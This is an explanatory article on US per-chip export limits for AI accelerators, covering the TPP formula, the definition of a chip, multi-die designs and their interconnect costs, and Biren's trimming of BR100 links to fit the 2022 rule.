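# Splitting AI accelerators into smaller dies, packages or boards to stay under per-chip limits

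## What is a per-chip limit, and what counts as one chip?

A per-chip limit is a legal threshold on the computing power of a single chip. A seller needs a licence for a chip above the threshold, but can usually sell the same customer any number of chips below it without one. The best-known limit comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022), or BIS, the US Commerce Department agency that writes and applies the country's export rules. In October 2022 it began to require licences for sales of the most powerful AI chips to China. It added two entries to its control list: 3A090 for the chips, and 4A090 for computers and assemblies that contain them.

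AI accelerators are processors that do the matrix arithmetic behind AI models much faster than ordinary processors. A maker can build an accelerator as one large piece of silicon or as several smaller pieces joined together. If the limit applies to each piece separately, a product that would exceed it as a single piece can comply when it is split into several. Whether this works depends on what counts as one chip under the rule, and people use the word "chip" for at least three different objects.

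### From wafer to cluster

NVIDIA's H100, an accelerator announced in 2022, starts as part of a wafer, a thin disc of silicon on which a factory prints many copies of the same circuit. A factory that makes chips to other companies' designs is called a foundry, and the H100's foundry is TSMC in Taiwan. The wafer is then cut into dies, each a single piece of silicon with one copy of the circuit. NVIDIA (2022) reports that the H100's die has an area of 814 square millimetres and contains 80 billion transistors. The full design has 144 identical computing blocks, of which the faster version of the H100 uses 132 and the slower version uses 114.

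A bare die can't be plugged in directly, so a packaging firm mounts it on a base with electrical contacts, places memory beside it and seals everything into a package. The H100's package holds one logic die and five working stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which together store 80 gigabytes. Other accelerators have two or more logic dies in one package. Dies designed to be combined this way are called chiplets.

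The package then goes onto a board. The H100 comes on a module called SXM5, which sits in a purpose-built server, or on a PCIe card, which fits a standard expansion slot. A server with several boards is called a node, and NVIDIA lists nodes with four or eight H100s on SXM modules. Inside the node, NVIDIA's own interconnect, NVLink, carries 900 gigabytes per second to and from each H100, compared with 128 for the standard PCIe connection. Nodes are connected to form clusters. NVIDIA says NVLink switches can connect up to 32 nodes, or 256 H100s, and data centres connect far more using ordinary networks.

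A foundry engineer who talks about a chip usually means the die. A buyer more often means the package, or the board with the package already on it, since that is what has a price. Product names can be ambiguous too. The name "H100 NVL" can refer to one board or two, and the published performance differs by more than a factor of two. NVIDIA (2023) lists it in a data sheet next to the single-board versions, with 188 gigabytes of memory and 7,916 trillion 8-bit operations per second. According to a footnote in the vendor page Advanced HPC's *NVIDIA H100 Tensor Core GPU*, these figures are preliminary and describe two PCIe cards joined by a bridge. Another vendor page, OpenZeka's *NVIDIA H100 Tensor Core GPU*, lists 94 gigabytes and 3,341 trillion operations per second for one board.

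### The US measure, worked for the H100

BIS rates chips by total processing performance, or TPP. The definition comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the rule that revised the 2022 controls:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation, summed over all processing units on the integrated circuit

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. A multiply-accumulate computes A × B + C, the basic step of matrix multiplication. The formula multiplies by 2 because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is normally the figure on the data sheet. The bit length is the size, in bits, of the numbers being multiplied. Including it puts different number formats on one scale. For example, a chip that performs 600 trillion operations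 per second at 8 bits and a chip that performs 300 trillion at 16 bits both come to 4,800, which is the main US limit.

Two of the technical notes greatly affect a chip's TPP. If the chip works at several bit lengths, the exporter must use whichever gives the highest TPP. The exporter must also count only dense performance, which excludes the doubled rate that many accelerators advertise for skipping some of the zeros in "sparse" matrices.

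NVIDIA's headline figure for the H100 on its SXM module is 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second. This is a sparse figure, and the dense one is half of it, as the University of Tübingen's *H100* notes in its documentation for a cluster that uses these accelerators. The calculation is then short:

3,958 ÷ 2 = 1,979 trillion dense operations per second

1,979 × 8 bits = 15,832 TPP

The H100 therefore scores about 15,800, or 3.3 times the limit of 4,800. The score is the same at 16 bits, because the dense rate is half as high and the numbers are twice as long. At 64 bits, the rate is 67 trillion operations per second, which gives a score of 4,288. The instruction to take the highest value matters because the 64-bit score alone would put the chip under the limit.

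The same multiplication gives very different results depending on which unit is counted. The table uses dense 8-bit rates derived from the NVIDIA and OpenZeka listings. The last two rows add up the peak rates of separate boards, which is not part of the TPP definition for a single integrated circuit.

| Counted unit | Trillion dense 8-bit operations per second | Multiplied by 8 bits | Multiple of 4,800 |
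|---|---|---|---|
| One H100 PCIe board | 1,513 | 12,104 | 2.5 |
| One H100 NVL board | 1,671 | 13,364 | 2.8 |
| One H100 SXM board | 1,979 | 15,832 | 3.3 |
| H100 NVL listed as a pair of boards | 3,958 | 31,664 | 6.6 |
| Node with eight H100 SXM boards | 15,832 | 126,656 | 26 |
| 256 linked H100 SXM boards | 506,624 | 4,052,992 | 844 |

The same die design can have different TPPs in different products. The PCIe and SXM versions of the H100 share a die design but have different numbers of blocks switched on, and their TPPs differ by almost 4,000 points. CSET, a research centre on security and technology at Georgetown University, notes that a bare die can have a higher TPP than the finished product, because makers often reduce performance during testing and packaging. But when a package contains several dies, each die has a lower TPP than the whole package. A foundry assessing a die and a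 customs officer assessing the finished product can therefore get different numbers for what each calls the chip.

### Why the limit is on the chip

Regulators have also measured the combined performance of many chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) introduced adjusted peak performance, a measure for computers, following an agreement in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their export controls. The measure is still in force in a separate entry for digital computers. In its 2023 rule, the Bureau contrasted this aggregate measure with 3A090 and 4A090, which depend on "the performance of a single chip".

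A chip's performance is easier to rate than a computer's. Under the 2023 rule, the exporter uses the highest value that the manufacturer claims in its sales literature, so calculating the rating takes only a data sheet and one multiplication. A border official can repeat the calculation from the model number. A server's performance depends on how many accelerators it contains, which can change after the sale. BIS also extended the chip controls to larger machines through entry 4A090, which covers any computer or assembly containing even one chip that reaches the main limits in 3A090. When a commenter asked for an exemption for computers with a single such chip, BIS refused because exporters could then avoid the chip limit by building the chip into something larger.

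Commenters on the 2022 version of the calculation complained that "operations" had no consistent meaning in the industry and that companies could work out the total in several ways. BIS agreed and wrote the TPP definition in response.

A weakness of this approach is that developers train large AI models by spreading the work over many accelerators, so total computing power and the speed of the links matter much more to them than the size of each piece. Suppose NVIDIA had built the H100 as four equal dies. Each would have a TPP of about 3,960, which is below 4,800 if each die counts alone, but the four together would have the same peak performance as before. On CSET's reading, US export law defines "integrated circuit" broadly enough to include several packages on one board, so this split would not avoid the US limit. In 2023, BIS described a related workaround, buying more of the smaller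 chips "which, if combined, would be equally powerful as restricted chips", and responded by adding a second test based on performance per unit of die area. In that workaround, the buyer combines the chips after the sale, and the maker doesn't have to divide anything.

More recently, the US government has added a much larger limit that applies per data centre. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes a rule, in force since 19 November 2026, that requires exporters to have a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that gives Chinese companies remote access to more than 12 million TPP in aggregate. Linked data centres count as one. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) relays TechCrunch's estimate that this equals roughly 750 H100s, and dividing 12 million by the H100's TPP of 15,832 gives 758. The National Law Review's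 *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the data-centre rule applies to hardware already covered by 3A090, 4A090 and a few related entries, so a chip still has to reach a per-chip threshold before the larger total becomes relevant.

### Whom the US limits bind

Per-chip limits most obviously apply to companies that sell chips to China. The 2022 rule covered exports, re-exports from third countries and transfers "to or within" China. A year later, BIS extended the requirement to 43 more countries, by CSET's count, and to companies with headquarters or a parent in China, wherever they take delivery. The November 2026 rule added five countries to the list, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

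Exporters must apply for a licence for any chip that exceeds the limit, and the government decides how to treat the application. For most of the period, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presumed it would refuse applications for China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for certain chips. The practical effect of a per-chip limit can therefore change a good deal even when the number stays the same.

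The limits also bind factories outside the United States. A Chinese company that wants TSMC to make its accelerator has to send the design files abroad. Since 2022 it has needed a US licence to do so if the chip is over the limit and its engineers used American design software, as CSET explains. A foundry that accepts the files without a licence risks becoming part of the violation. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) required foundries to investigate further when a customer's design files indicate a product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out additional checks for foundries and packaging firms. Chinese designers that depend on foreign foundries are probably the most important group for the subject of splitting, because they have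 a direct reason to keep their own chips under the US limit.

In practice, a Chinese company that designs a chip and has it made in a Chinese factory gains little from staying under 4,800, because no exporter or foreign foundry is involved that could refuse the order. The legal text leaves some room for argument, since the controls mention transfers within China and can also reach foreign-made chips if the factory used American equipment. But BIS wrote in 2023 that its list-based controls were meant for "key gateway items" that Chinese companies need and that China does not make. The United States relies mainly on restricting manufacturing equipment to limit China's domestic production. If such a company divides its accelerator into several dies, it is probably doing so for manufacturing reasons.

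### Three things that look alike

Manufacturing defects are a common reason to divide a chip into smaller dies. Defects land more or less at random on a wafer, and a single one in the wrong place can ruin a die. A larger die is more likely to be ruined, and wastes more silicon when it is. Smaller dies therefore improve the yield, which is the share of dies that are usable. A company with this problem would split its design even without export controls.

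Companies also cut products down for particular markets, which need not involve splitting them. Under the 2022 rule, a chip could avoid the control if its links to other chips were slow enough, and CSET describes how NVIDIA designed its chips for China around that criterion. These were complete accelerators with reduced link speed, and they complied with the law at the time. BIS concluded that such chips could still provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability" and dropped the link-speed criterion in 2023.

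Splitting to stay under a limit means dividing the same total computing power among pieces so that each one passes. This works only if the rule counts the pieces separately. If the law adds up all the dies in a package, a designer gains nothing under a TPP limit by using two dies instead of one, so evasion is a poor explanation for a two-die package.

These motives can be hard to tell apart from the outside, since a package with two dies looks the same whatever the reason for it. If a company settled on two dies before the rule existed, the rule was not the reason. Other useful evidence is whether the company sells the same design in countries where no limit applies, and whether it changed its published figures after the rule came out. One product can reflect more than one motive, for instance if a company chose two dies for yield and later slowed the links between them to fit a new threshold.

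## How can several small dies do the work of one large chip, and what is lost?

AI models spend most of their computing time on matrix multiplications, which software can split into blocks for several dies to compute at the same time. The dies then have to exchange partial results, and sometimes one die needs data from memory attached to another. These transfers are the main reason splitting reduces performance. They take little time when the dies share a package and a fast link, but much more when the dies are on separate boards with ordinary connections.

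### Why companies split dies without any legal reason

A lithography machine prints a circuit by projecting light through a mask, called a reticle, onto one part of the wafer at a time. The area it can cover in a single exposure sets the maximum size of an ordinary die. *MCM-GPU* (Arunkumar, Bolotin and colleagues, 2017) put this maximum at about 800 square millimetres. NVIDIA's large accelerators have been close to it for years. *Dissecting How Die Scaling Breaks GPU Fine-grained Scheduling* (Fan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists the V100 at 815 square millimetres, the A100 at 826 and the H100 at 814.

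A designer who wants more silicon in one product than a single exposure can pattern normally has to use more than one die. NVIDIA did so in Blackwell, the generation after the H100, which it describes as two "reticle-limited dies", meaning that each is about as large as one exposure allows. US export limits can't explain this design, because one die alone has more than six times the permitted TPP of 4,800. NVIDIA lists 15,000 trillion dense 4-bit operations per second for Blackwell Ultra, the later version, which gives a TPP of 60,000 for the package and 30,000 for each die.

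Yield is the other main reason. The simplest model assumes that defects land independently of each other and that any one of them ruins the die:

Y = exp(−A × D)

The yield is Y = exp(−AD), where A is the area of the die and D is the number of defects per unit of area. At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, the H100's 8.14-square-centimetre die has a yield of exp(−0.814), or about 44%. A die of half that area has a yield of exp(−0.407), or about 67%.

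This only helps if the manufacturer tests the dies before joining them. The chance that two untested half-size dies are both good is 0.67 × 0.67, which is 44% again. With testing, the packaging firm can discard the bad dies and pair the good ones, so the same wafer area gives about 50% more complete products.

The benefit grows quickly as defects become more common. At an illustrative 0.3 defects per square centimetre, the full-size die yields 9% and the half-size die 30%. This matters for Chinese designers. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) describes yields as poor on the 7-nanometre-class processes of SMIC, China's leading foundry, and attributes this to immature processes, export controls and the difficulty of making dies as large as Huawei's.

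The formula overstates the problem for large dies because makers can switch off a defective block and sell the rest. NVIDIA does this with the H100, and Fan and colleagues report that the two-die Blackwell B200 has 148 of its 160 computing blocks enabled. Many of the 56% of dies that fail in the simple model are therefore still saleable. Splitting also has drawbacks that the formula leaves out, since the links take up silicon and a packaging failure can waste several good dies at once.

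At the Hot Chips conference in August 2022, the Chinese company Biren presented the BR100, an accelerator with two compute dies. Biren estimated that it had 30% more performance and 20% better yield than a single-die design, according to Mujtaba's *Birentech Details China’s Most Powerful GPU, The Biren BR100*. Biren didn't build the single-die design, and Mujtaba's report doesn't give its size.

Both numbers look plausible if Biren was comparing the BR100 with the largest die it could have printed. The BR100 has 1,074 square millimetres of silicon in total, 30% more than the A100's single die. ServeTheHome's live report of the talk, *Biren BR100 GPU for Datacenter Compute and AI Workloads*, gives the size of each compute die as about 477 square millimetres, as the reporter heard it. At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, a die of this size yields 62%, which is 18 percentage points more than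 a die the size of the H100's.

Biren also wanted to sell several products from one design. The BR104 card has one compute die and half the BR100's performance. It is cheaper to make, and ServeTheHome notes that Biren could produce it without preparing a new die for manufacture. Biren presented the design two months before the US limits appeared, but later changed the chip in response to them.

### How the pieces are joined again

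Inside a package, dies can sit side by side on an interposer, a thin layer with much finer wiring than a circuit board. The signals travel only a short distance over many parallel wires. NVIDIA lists the bandwidth between Blackwell Ultra's two dies as 10 terabytes per second, without specifying whether this counts both directions combined. Biren's link is far slower, at 896 gigabytes per second (GB/s), as is the one in Huawei's Ascend 910C, at up to 540 GB/s.

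NVIDIA gives no energy figure for its die link. *Programmable Probabilistic Computer with 1,000,000 p-bits* (2026) cites targets for UCIe, an industry standard for connecting chiplets, of 0.25 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per bit for advanced packages and 0.5 for standard ones. *Link Quality Aware Pathfinding for Chiplet Interconnects* (2026) lists a working 3-nanometre circuit by Melek and colleagues that comes close to these targets, using 0.29 picojoules per bit on an interposer and 0.52 on an ordinary organic base.

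The interposer's larger advantage is how much data it carries across each millimetre of the die's edge. Melek and colleagues' design carries 5.27 terabits per second per millimetre on the interposer and 0.448 on the organic base. At these densities, a link of 10 terabytes per second would need about 15 millimetres of edge on the interposer. On the organic base it would need about 180 millimetres, which is more than the 113-millimetre perimeter of a square die of 800 square millimetres.

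A signal between packages has to cross a circuit board and often a connector and a cable. NVIDIA's current NVLink carries 1.8 TB/s per accelerator, counting both directions, which is twice the H100's rate. The latest version of PCIe, the standard connection to the host processor, carries 256 GB/s. Accelerators don't have to share a node to get NVLink's bandwidth, since NVIDIA's GB300 NVL72 system uses it to connect 72 of them across a rack.

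Sending data over a copper link of up to one metre takes about ten times as much energy as sending it inside the package. Kohli and Teissier (2026), in *VCSEL-based CPO for Scale-Up in A.I. Datacenter*, estimate that such a link uses 5 picojoules per bit. About 3.5 of those are used to move the data from the processor to the edge of the board, mostly because the circuits have to correct for distortion in the copper.

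Longer links usually need optical fibre. Each accelerator in NVIDIA's GB300 NVL72 has a network throughput of 800 gigabits (100 gigabytes) per second for traffic beyond the rack. Kohli and Teissier estimate that conventional plug-in optical modules use 13.5 picojoules per bit, and that optics in the same package as the processor use about 8. For a simplified type of plug-in module, they estimate 10, whereas *Accelerating Frontier MoE Training with 3D Integrated Optics* (2025) gives 13. Both papers promote a competing optical technology, so their figures for existing equipment are best treated as rough.

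| Connection | Current example | Bandwidth per accelerator | Energy per bit, picojoules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Die to die in a package | Blackwell Ultra's internal link | 10 TB/s, direction not stated | 0.25 to 0.5 (UCIe targets) |
| Package to package in a node or rack | NVLink, fifth generation | 1.8 TB/s, both directions | About 5 (copper, up to 1 m) |
| Package to host processor | PCIe, sixth generation | 256 GB/s, both directions | No figure |
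| Rack to rack | GB300 NVL72 network link | 100 GB/s | About 8 to 13.5 (optical) |

Bandwidth falls at each level largely because of the energy needed to move data. Moving 10 TB/s takes 40 watts at 0.5 picojoules per bit, 400 watts at 5 picojoules and 1,080 watts at 13.5. For comparison, the whole Blackwell Ultra package uses at most 1,400 watts. A maker could in principle give separate boards the bandwidth of a die-to-die link, but communication would then use a large part of the power.

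The bandwidth gap between these levels has also persisted. In 2017, Arunkumar and colleagues put the available bandwidth at about 1.5 TB/s inside a package and 256 GB/s across a board. Both have since grown roughly sevenfold, and a link inside the package is still five to six times as fast as one outside it.

### The cost of splitting one layer

In this example, the H100 is again divided into four equal pieces, which together run one layer of a transformer, the design behind most language models. The layer has a width of 8,192, meaning it represents each token (a word or part of a word) as 8,192 numbers. It processes 4,096 tokens at once, and each number takes up 16 bits.

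A standard layer of this width has 12 × 8,192², or about 805 million, weights. Each weight needs one multiplication and one addition per token, and an undivided H100 performs 989 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second:

2 × 805 million × 4,096 ≈ 6.6 trillion operations

6.6 trillion ÷ 989 trillion per second ≈ 6.7 milliseconds

The four pieces together also need 6.7 milliseconds, but they have to communicate as well. Each piece holds a quarter of every weight matrix. At two points in the layer, each piece has a partial result for all the tokens, and all four need the sum before they can continue. An operation called an all-reduce adds the partial results and gives each piece the total.

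A common method arranges the pieces in a ring. Each piece divides its array of partial results into four parts. In three steps, the pieces pass parts to their neighbours and add what they receive to their own, after which every piece holds one quarter of the finished sum. Three more steps pass the finished quarters round the ring. Each piece therefore sends six quarters, or 1.5 times the size of the array:

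4,096 × 8,192 × 2 bytes ≈ 67 megabytes per array

2 all-reduces × 1.5 × 67 megabytes ≈ 201 megabytes sent by each piece

The time this takes depends on the link. The bandwidths in the table are for one direction, so they are half the totals that manufacturers advertise. The 5 TB/s figure is correct only if NVIDIA's 10 TB/s includes both directions.

| Link between the pieces | Bandwidth in each direction | Time for two all-reduces | Speed compared with the undivided chip |
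|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell-type link inside a package | 5 TB/s | 0.04 ms | 99% |
| NVLink, as on the H100 | 450 GB/s | 0.45 ms | 94% |
| PCIe, as on the H100 | 64 GB/s | 3.1 ms | 68% |

For this workload, splitting the chip within the package reduces speed by less than 1%, compared with 6% for splitting across boards with NVLink and about a third with PCIe.

This simple calculation assumes that the pieces compute at their peak rate, that they never compute and communicate at the same time, and that the links always run at full speed. It leaves out the work of comparing tokens with one another, which would add several per cent to the computing time. Real accelerators run below their peak rate and can do some of their communication while computing, so the real penalty could be smaller.

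However, this estimate favors splitting because it assumes that each quarter-size piece has as much NVLink bandwidth as a whole H100. If the four pieces had to share that bandwidth, each would have about 112 GB/s in each direction, the exchanges would take 1.8 milliseconds, and the speed would fall to 79%. A maker who wants small pieces to work well together has to devote a larger share of their silicon and power to links.

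The penalty also grows with the number of pieces. If 32 of the quarter-size pieces shared this layer over 450 GB/s links, the computing time would fall to 0.83 milliseconds, but exchanging data would take 0.58 milliseconds. This is because each piece would have less to compute but almost as much to send. *ChipLight* (2026) describes the same pattern in simulations of whole training clusters with H100-like dies. Throughput first rose in proportion to total computing power, then hit a "communication wall". Chiplets alone couldn't fully overcome it, but combining them with optical links helped a great deal.

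### Two dies in practice: Blackwell

NVIDIA can't make Blackwell as a single die, so nobody can compare its speed with that of an undivided version. The closest available comparison is a simulation. Before NVIDIA sold any multi-die accelerators, Arunkumar and colleagues simulated one with four dies in a package and ran 48 programs on it. After they adapted the design to keep data close to the die that used it, its speed was within 10% of that of a hypothetical single die with the same resources. It was also 26.8% faster than an equally equipped system made of separate accelerators.

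The result depended heavily on link bandwidth. In an earlier version of the design, memory-intensive programs slowed by 12% when each link was cut from 6 TB/s to 1.5 TB/s, by 40% at 768 GB/s, and by 57% at 384 GB/s. As a rule of thumb, Arunkumar and colleagues calculated that the links should have at least as much bandwidth as all the package's memory combined. Blackwell Ultra meets this standard, with a 10 TB/s link and 8 TB/s of memory bandwidth.

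NVIDIA presents the B200's two dies to software as one accelerator with a shared memory, so programmers can ignore the boundary, but crossing it takes time. Fan and colleagues found that reading from the other die's memory took 67% longer than reading from the nearer memory (920 clock cycles against 552). Some of this delay comes from size alone. On the H200, which has the same single-die design as the H100, reading from the far side of the chip took 34% longer, so a fair estimate of the penalty for splitting is less than 67%.

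Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured memory access across the boundary between dies on eight B300s, Blackwell Ultra accelerators, in *Characterizing CUDA Locality Domains on Blackwell GPUs*. A single access to the other die's memory took 193 nanoseconds longer than a local one. Reading a long stream of data from the other die reached about 73% of the local bandwidth. The delay almost disappeared when a die read the same data repeatedly, because it could keep a copy in its own cache, a small, fast memory close to the computing blocks.

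These differences affect some programs and not others. By default, NVIDIA's software spreads data evenly over the memory of both dies. When Wang and colleagues instead kept the data and computing for certain matrix multiplications on the same die, the multiplications ran 1.37 times as fast. The same approach did not consistently speed up an attention calculation (the step in which a model compares tokens), and placing all the data for a large copying task on one die made it 47% slower. Software that accounts for physical distance can therefore recover some of the loss, but only if programmers tune it for each task.

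### Huawei's Ascend 910C and its clusters

Huawei's Ascend 910C also has two identical compute dies in one package. Patel and colleagues report that SMIC made some of these dies and TSMC others. *Ascend to Science* (Xue, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that each die performs 379 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second and has 64 gigabytes of memory with a bandwidth of 1.6 TB/s. The package therefore performs about 758 trillion operations per second, roughly three quarters of the H100's figure. Each die has a TPP of about 6,060, so it would exceed 4,800 even under a rule that counted the dies separately.

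The link between the two dies is much weaker than Blackwell's. *StrataCL* (Hu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) puts its total bandwidth at up to 540 GB/s, about a sixth of the package's combined memory bandwidth. By Arunkumar and colleagues' rule of thumb, software that treated the package as one large chip would often have to wait for data. This is probably one reason Huawei's own software assigns work to individual dies. In the system described in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025), each die can host one "expert", a section of the model that handles only some of the tokens.

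Huawei puts more effort into the links between packages. Its CloudMatrix384 system joins 384 packages, or 768 dies, through a network called the Unified Bus. The packages sit in 48 nodes of eight, which fill 12 racks, and another four racks hold only switches. Hu and colleagues measured the following one-way bandwidths and delays:

| Location of the two dies | Bandwidth | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Same package | 210 GB/s | 0.2 microseconds |
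| Same node | 170 GB/s | 0.7 microseconds |
| Different nodes | 150 GB/s | 2.1 microseconds |

Huawei's bandwidth falls by only 29% between the first row and the last, whereas NVIDIA's falls by more than four fifths as soon as data leaves the package. Huawei's drop is small largely because its link between dies is slow. Still, bandwidth between two dies in a CloudMatrix384 depends fairly little on whether they share a package or sit in different racks.

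In 2025, Zuo and colleagues, most of them at Huawei, claimed an even smaller difference, with bandwidth between nodes less than 3% lower than within a node and less than one microsecond of extra delay. Hu and colleagues, who also include Huawei staff, later measured a 12% loss and 1.4 microseconds of extra delay. The two teams may have used different kinds of transfer, but Hu and colleagues' numbers are safer to use for software that reads remote memory directly.

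Delay matters most when a model writes text for a single user, one token at a time. In the earlier example, each all-reduce would then carry only 16 kilobytes per piece, and two of them would take 12 steps round the ring. At the delays in the table, those steps add up to 2.4 microseconds inside a package and 25 microseconds between nodes. Reading the layer's weights from memory takes about 480 microseconds at the H100's memory speed, so the delay between nodes would add about 5% to that. The real figure would be higher because the pieces also have to coordinate. Hu and colleagues found that coordination took about 77% of the time in a 64-kilobyte ring exchange among Huawei's processors.

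Large systems lose substantial time to communication. Hu and colleagues cite earlier studies in which it took 10% to 40% of the time when many accelerators ran a language model together, and 30% to 45% in training. Small dies account for only part of this, because the largest models need many accelerators even when each one is as big as possible. But with smaller dies, more of the traffic has to cross a link.

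Better software can reduce the loss considerably. Huawei's standard communication software copies data into a separate area of memory before sending it. In one training test, this slowed simultaneous computation by 25%, compared with 13% for a version without the extra copies. On the same hardware, Hu and colleagues' own software, which also avoids the copies, made language-model training up to 1.4 times as fast and raised a running model's output by a factor of 1.9.

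Zuo and colleagues offer evidence that such a system can compete with one made of larger chips. Running the language model DeepSeek-R1, the CloudMatrix384 produced 1,943 tokens per second per package, compared with the 1,850 they quote for each H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, in DeepSeek's own service. Huawei made the comparison, which sets a controlled test against the average of a live service with varying demand. Even so, the result makes it hard to argue that a two-die package with a slow internal link is unsuitable for large models.

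Huawei also makes up for weaker packages by using more of them. Zuo and colleagues' efficiency figures imply about 1,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second for each package, compared with 5,000 trillion for a Blackwell Ultra. A CloudMatrix384 therefore has about 1.6 times the peak 8-bit performance of NVIDIA's 72-accelerator rack, but uses more than five times as many packages.

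## How did Biren redesign its two-die chip around the 2022 US limits?

After the United States announced its first AI chip limits in October 2022, Biren changed the published specifications of the BR100, its two-die accelerator. It kept both dies but dropped one of the eight links that connect the package to other accelerators. This brought the product under one of the two limits then in force if the US government treated the whole package as the chip, but made no difference if it treated each die as a chip.

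### The October 2022 test

The first version of entry 3A090 set two conditions, and a chip needed a licence only if it met both. In the text published by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), these were:

operations per second, in trillions × bit length ≥ 4,800

total transfer rate to and from other chips ≥ 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s)

The performance condition is an early form of TPP. The transfer rate is the total across all of a chip's inputs and outputs, in both directions, except those to volatile memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off. HBM is volatile, so an accelerator's connection to its own memory didn't count.

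The 600 GB/s condition probably reflects how buyers use these chips. BIS was concerned about Chinese supercomputers as well as AI, and both need many chips that exchange data quickly. A chip with slow links is less useful for either purpose, even if it computes fast.

The control applied only to chips that met both conditions, so slowing a chip's links was enough to avoid it. NVIDIA did this with the A800 and H800, its versions of the A100 and H100 for China. The H100's NVLink and PCIe connections have a combined bandwidth of 1,028 GB/s. If the H800 kept the full PCIe connection, its NVLink bandwidth had to be below 472 GB/s, about half the H100's. Its computing power could stay at more than three times the limit.

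NVIDIA told Reuters that the A800 met the government's test and "cannot be programmed to exceed it", according to eMarketer's *Chip designers slow down processors to dodge US-China sanctions*. This assurance addressed the rule's wording, which covered chips that "have or are programmable to have" the listed transfer rate, so a link that a customer could switch back on would still count. NVIDIA sold both products to China until the United States ended those exports too, according to TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #Alibaba*.

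### One die, two products

Biren, a Shanghai company founded in 2019, launched its first two products, the two-die BR100 and the single-die BR104, in August 2022. The Chinese news site Huanqiu explained at the time that both used the same die. Byrne and Demler reported in *Biren GPGPU Aims for the Clouds* that selected customers already had samples of the BR104. Biren planned volume production of the BR104 and the first samples of the BR100 for the last quarter of 2022, so the US rule arrived just as the company was preparing to sell its first products in quantity.

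Before the rule appeared, Biren's chief technology officer, Hong Zhou, attributed the two-die design to size, yield and product flexibility, according to eeNews Analog's *Chinese chiplet-based GPU claims performance record*. TSMC made the dies on a 7-nanometre process. Chips and Cheese's *Hot Chips 34* gets 537 square millimetres for each die by halving the total area of 1,074. ServeTheHome's reporter heard 477, which fits the total less well. At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, the estimated yield is 58% for the larger die size and 62% for the smaller.

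AIwire's *Chinese Startup Biren Details BR100 GPU* reports that the two dies appear to software as a single accelerator. Biren developed its own interconnect, BLink, for connections to other accelerators.

The original specifications, published by the hardware news site Wccftech, list 2,048 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or 16,384 under the US formula. This is 3.4 times the limit and, on paper, slightly more than the H100's score. The external connections total 640 GB/s, with 512 GB/s from BLink and 128 GB/s from PCIe.

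AIwire gives the external bandwidth as 2.3 TB/s and attributes it to BLink. That figure almost certainly includes memory bandwidth, since adding the BR100's 1.64 TB/s of memory bandwidth to the 640 GB/s gives 2.28 TB/s. The US rule counted only the 640 GB/s.

### From eight links to seven

Each BLink carries 64 GB/s, counting both directions. The original BR100 had eight of them:

8 × 64 + 128 = 640 GB/s

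With seven, the total is:

7 × 64 + 128 = 576 GB/s

SemiAnalysis' *How China’s Biren Is Attempting To Evade US Sanctions* identified this change, and the Financial Times report *Chinese chip designers slow down* (2022) supports it with archived copies of Biren's website. The specifications on the site implied 640 GB/s before the rule and, according to calculations by the research group Bernstein, 576 GB/s by November 2022.

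Biren gave up an eighth of its BLink bandwidth and stayed 24 GB/s under the limit. If a program used all the links evenly, its transfers would take about 14% longer. Given the share of training time that communication took in the studies mentioned earlier, training would be roughly 4% to 6% slower. The loss could be smaller inside a server with eight accelerators, because seven links are enough to connect each accelerator directly to the other seven. Before the rule, though, a Biren employee had told SemiAnalysis that the company planned to use all eight links, both within and between servers.

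Avoiding the performance limit would have meant a far larger sacrifice, more than 70% of the BR100's computing power. The chip was designed to run at 1 gigahertz and would have had to run below about 293 megahertz to score less than 4,800.

The Financial Times, citing a senior Biren engineer, reported that the company had begun to "tweak its designs to reduce processor speeds" in the hope that TSMC would make the chips. TechNode's summary of the report, *Alibaba and Biren slow chip performance to bypass US sanctions* (2022), adds that six people had described such redesigns at the two companies. These accounts are good evidence that Biren was responding to the rule, but they don't establish exactly what it altered in the hardware, because the known change in the specifications affects the links, not the processor speed.

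The evidence is too weak to support SemiAnalysis's conclusion that Biren was "clearly" trying to evade the sanctions. A company that actually removes a link to get under a published limit is complying with it, even if the regulator dislikes the result. It would be evasion if Biren intended to restore the link later, but SemiAnalysis offers no direct evidence of such a plan. It argues that Biren could have restored the link without anyone knowing.

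### The same chip under two readings

The BR100's new transfer rate is below 600 GB/s only if its two dies count as one chip. If each die counts as a separate chip, the 896 GB/s link between them is included in the total. SemiAnalysis argued that the text of the 2022 rule didn't specify whether the limit applied to dies or packages, although other parts of US export law may already have settled the question.

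The table applies both readings. A product needed a licence under 3A090 only if it reached 4,800 and 600 GB/s together.

| Product and counted unit | Performance score | Transfer rate counted | Over both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original BR100, package | 16,384 | 640 GB/s | Yes |
| Trimmed BR100, package | 16,384 | 576 GB/s | No |
| Trimmed BR100, each die | 8,192 | At least 896 GB/s | Yes |
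| BR104, package with the die link inactive | 8,192 | 384 GB/s | No |
| BR104, die with the unused link included | 8,192 | 1,280 GB/s | Yes |

Each die performs 1,024 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its score is 1,024 × 8 = 8,192, about 1.7 times the limit of 4,800. SemiAnalysis warns that Biren and the US government may count operations differently, but a single die would fall below the limit only if Biren's figure were more than about 70% too high.

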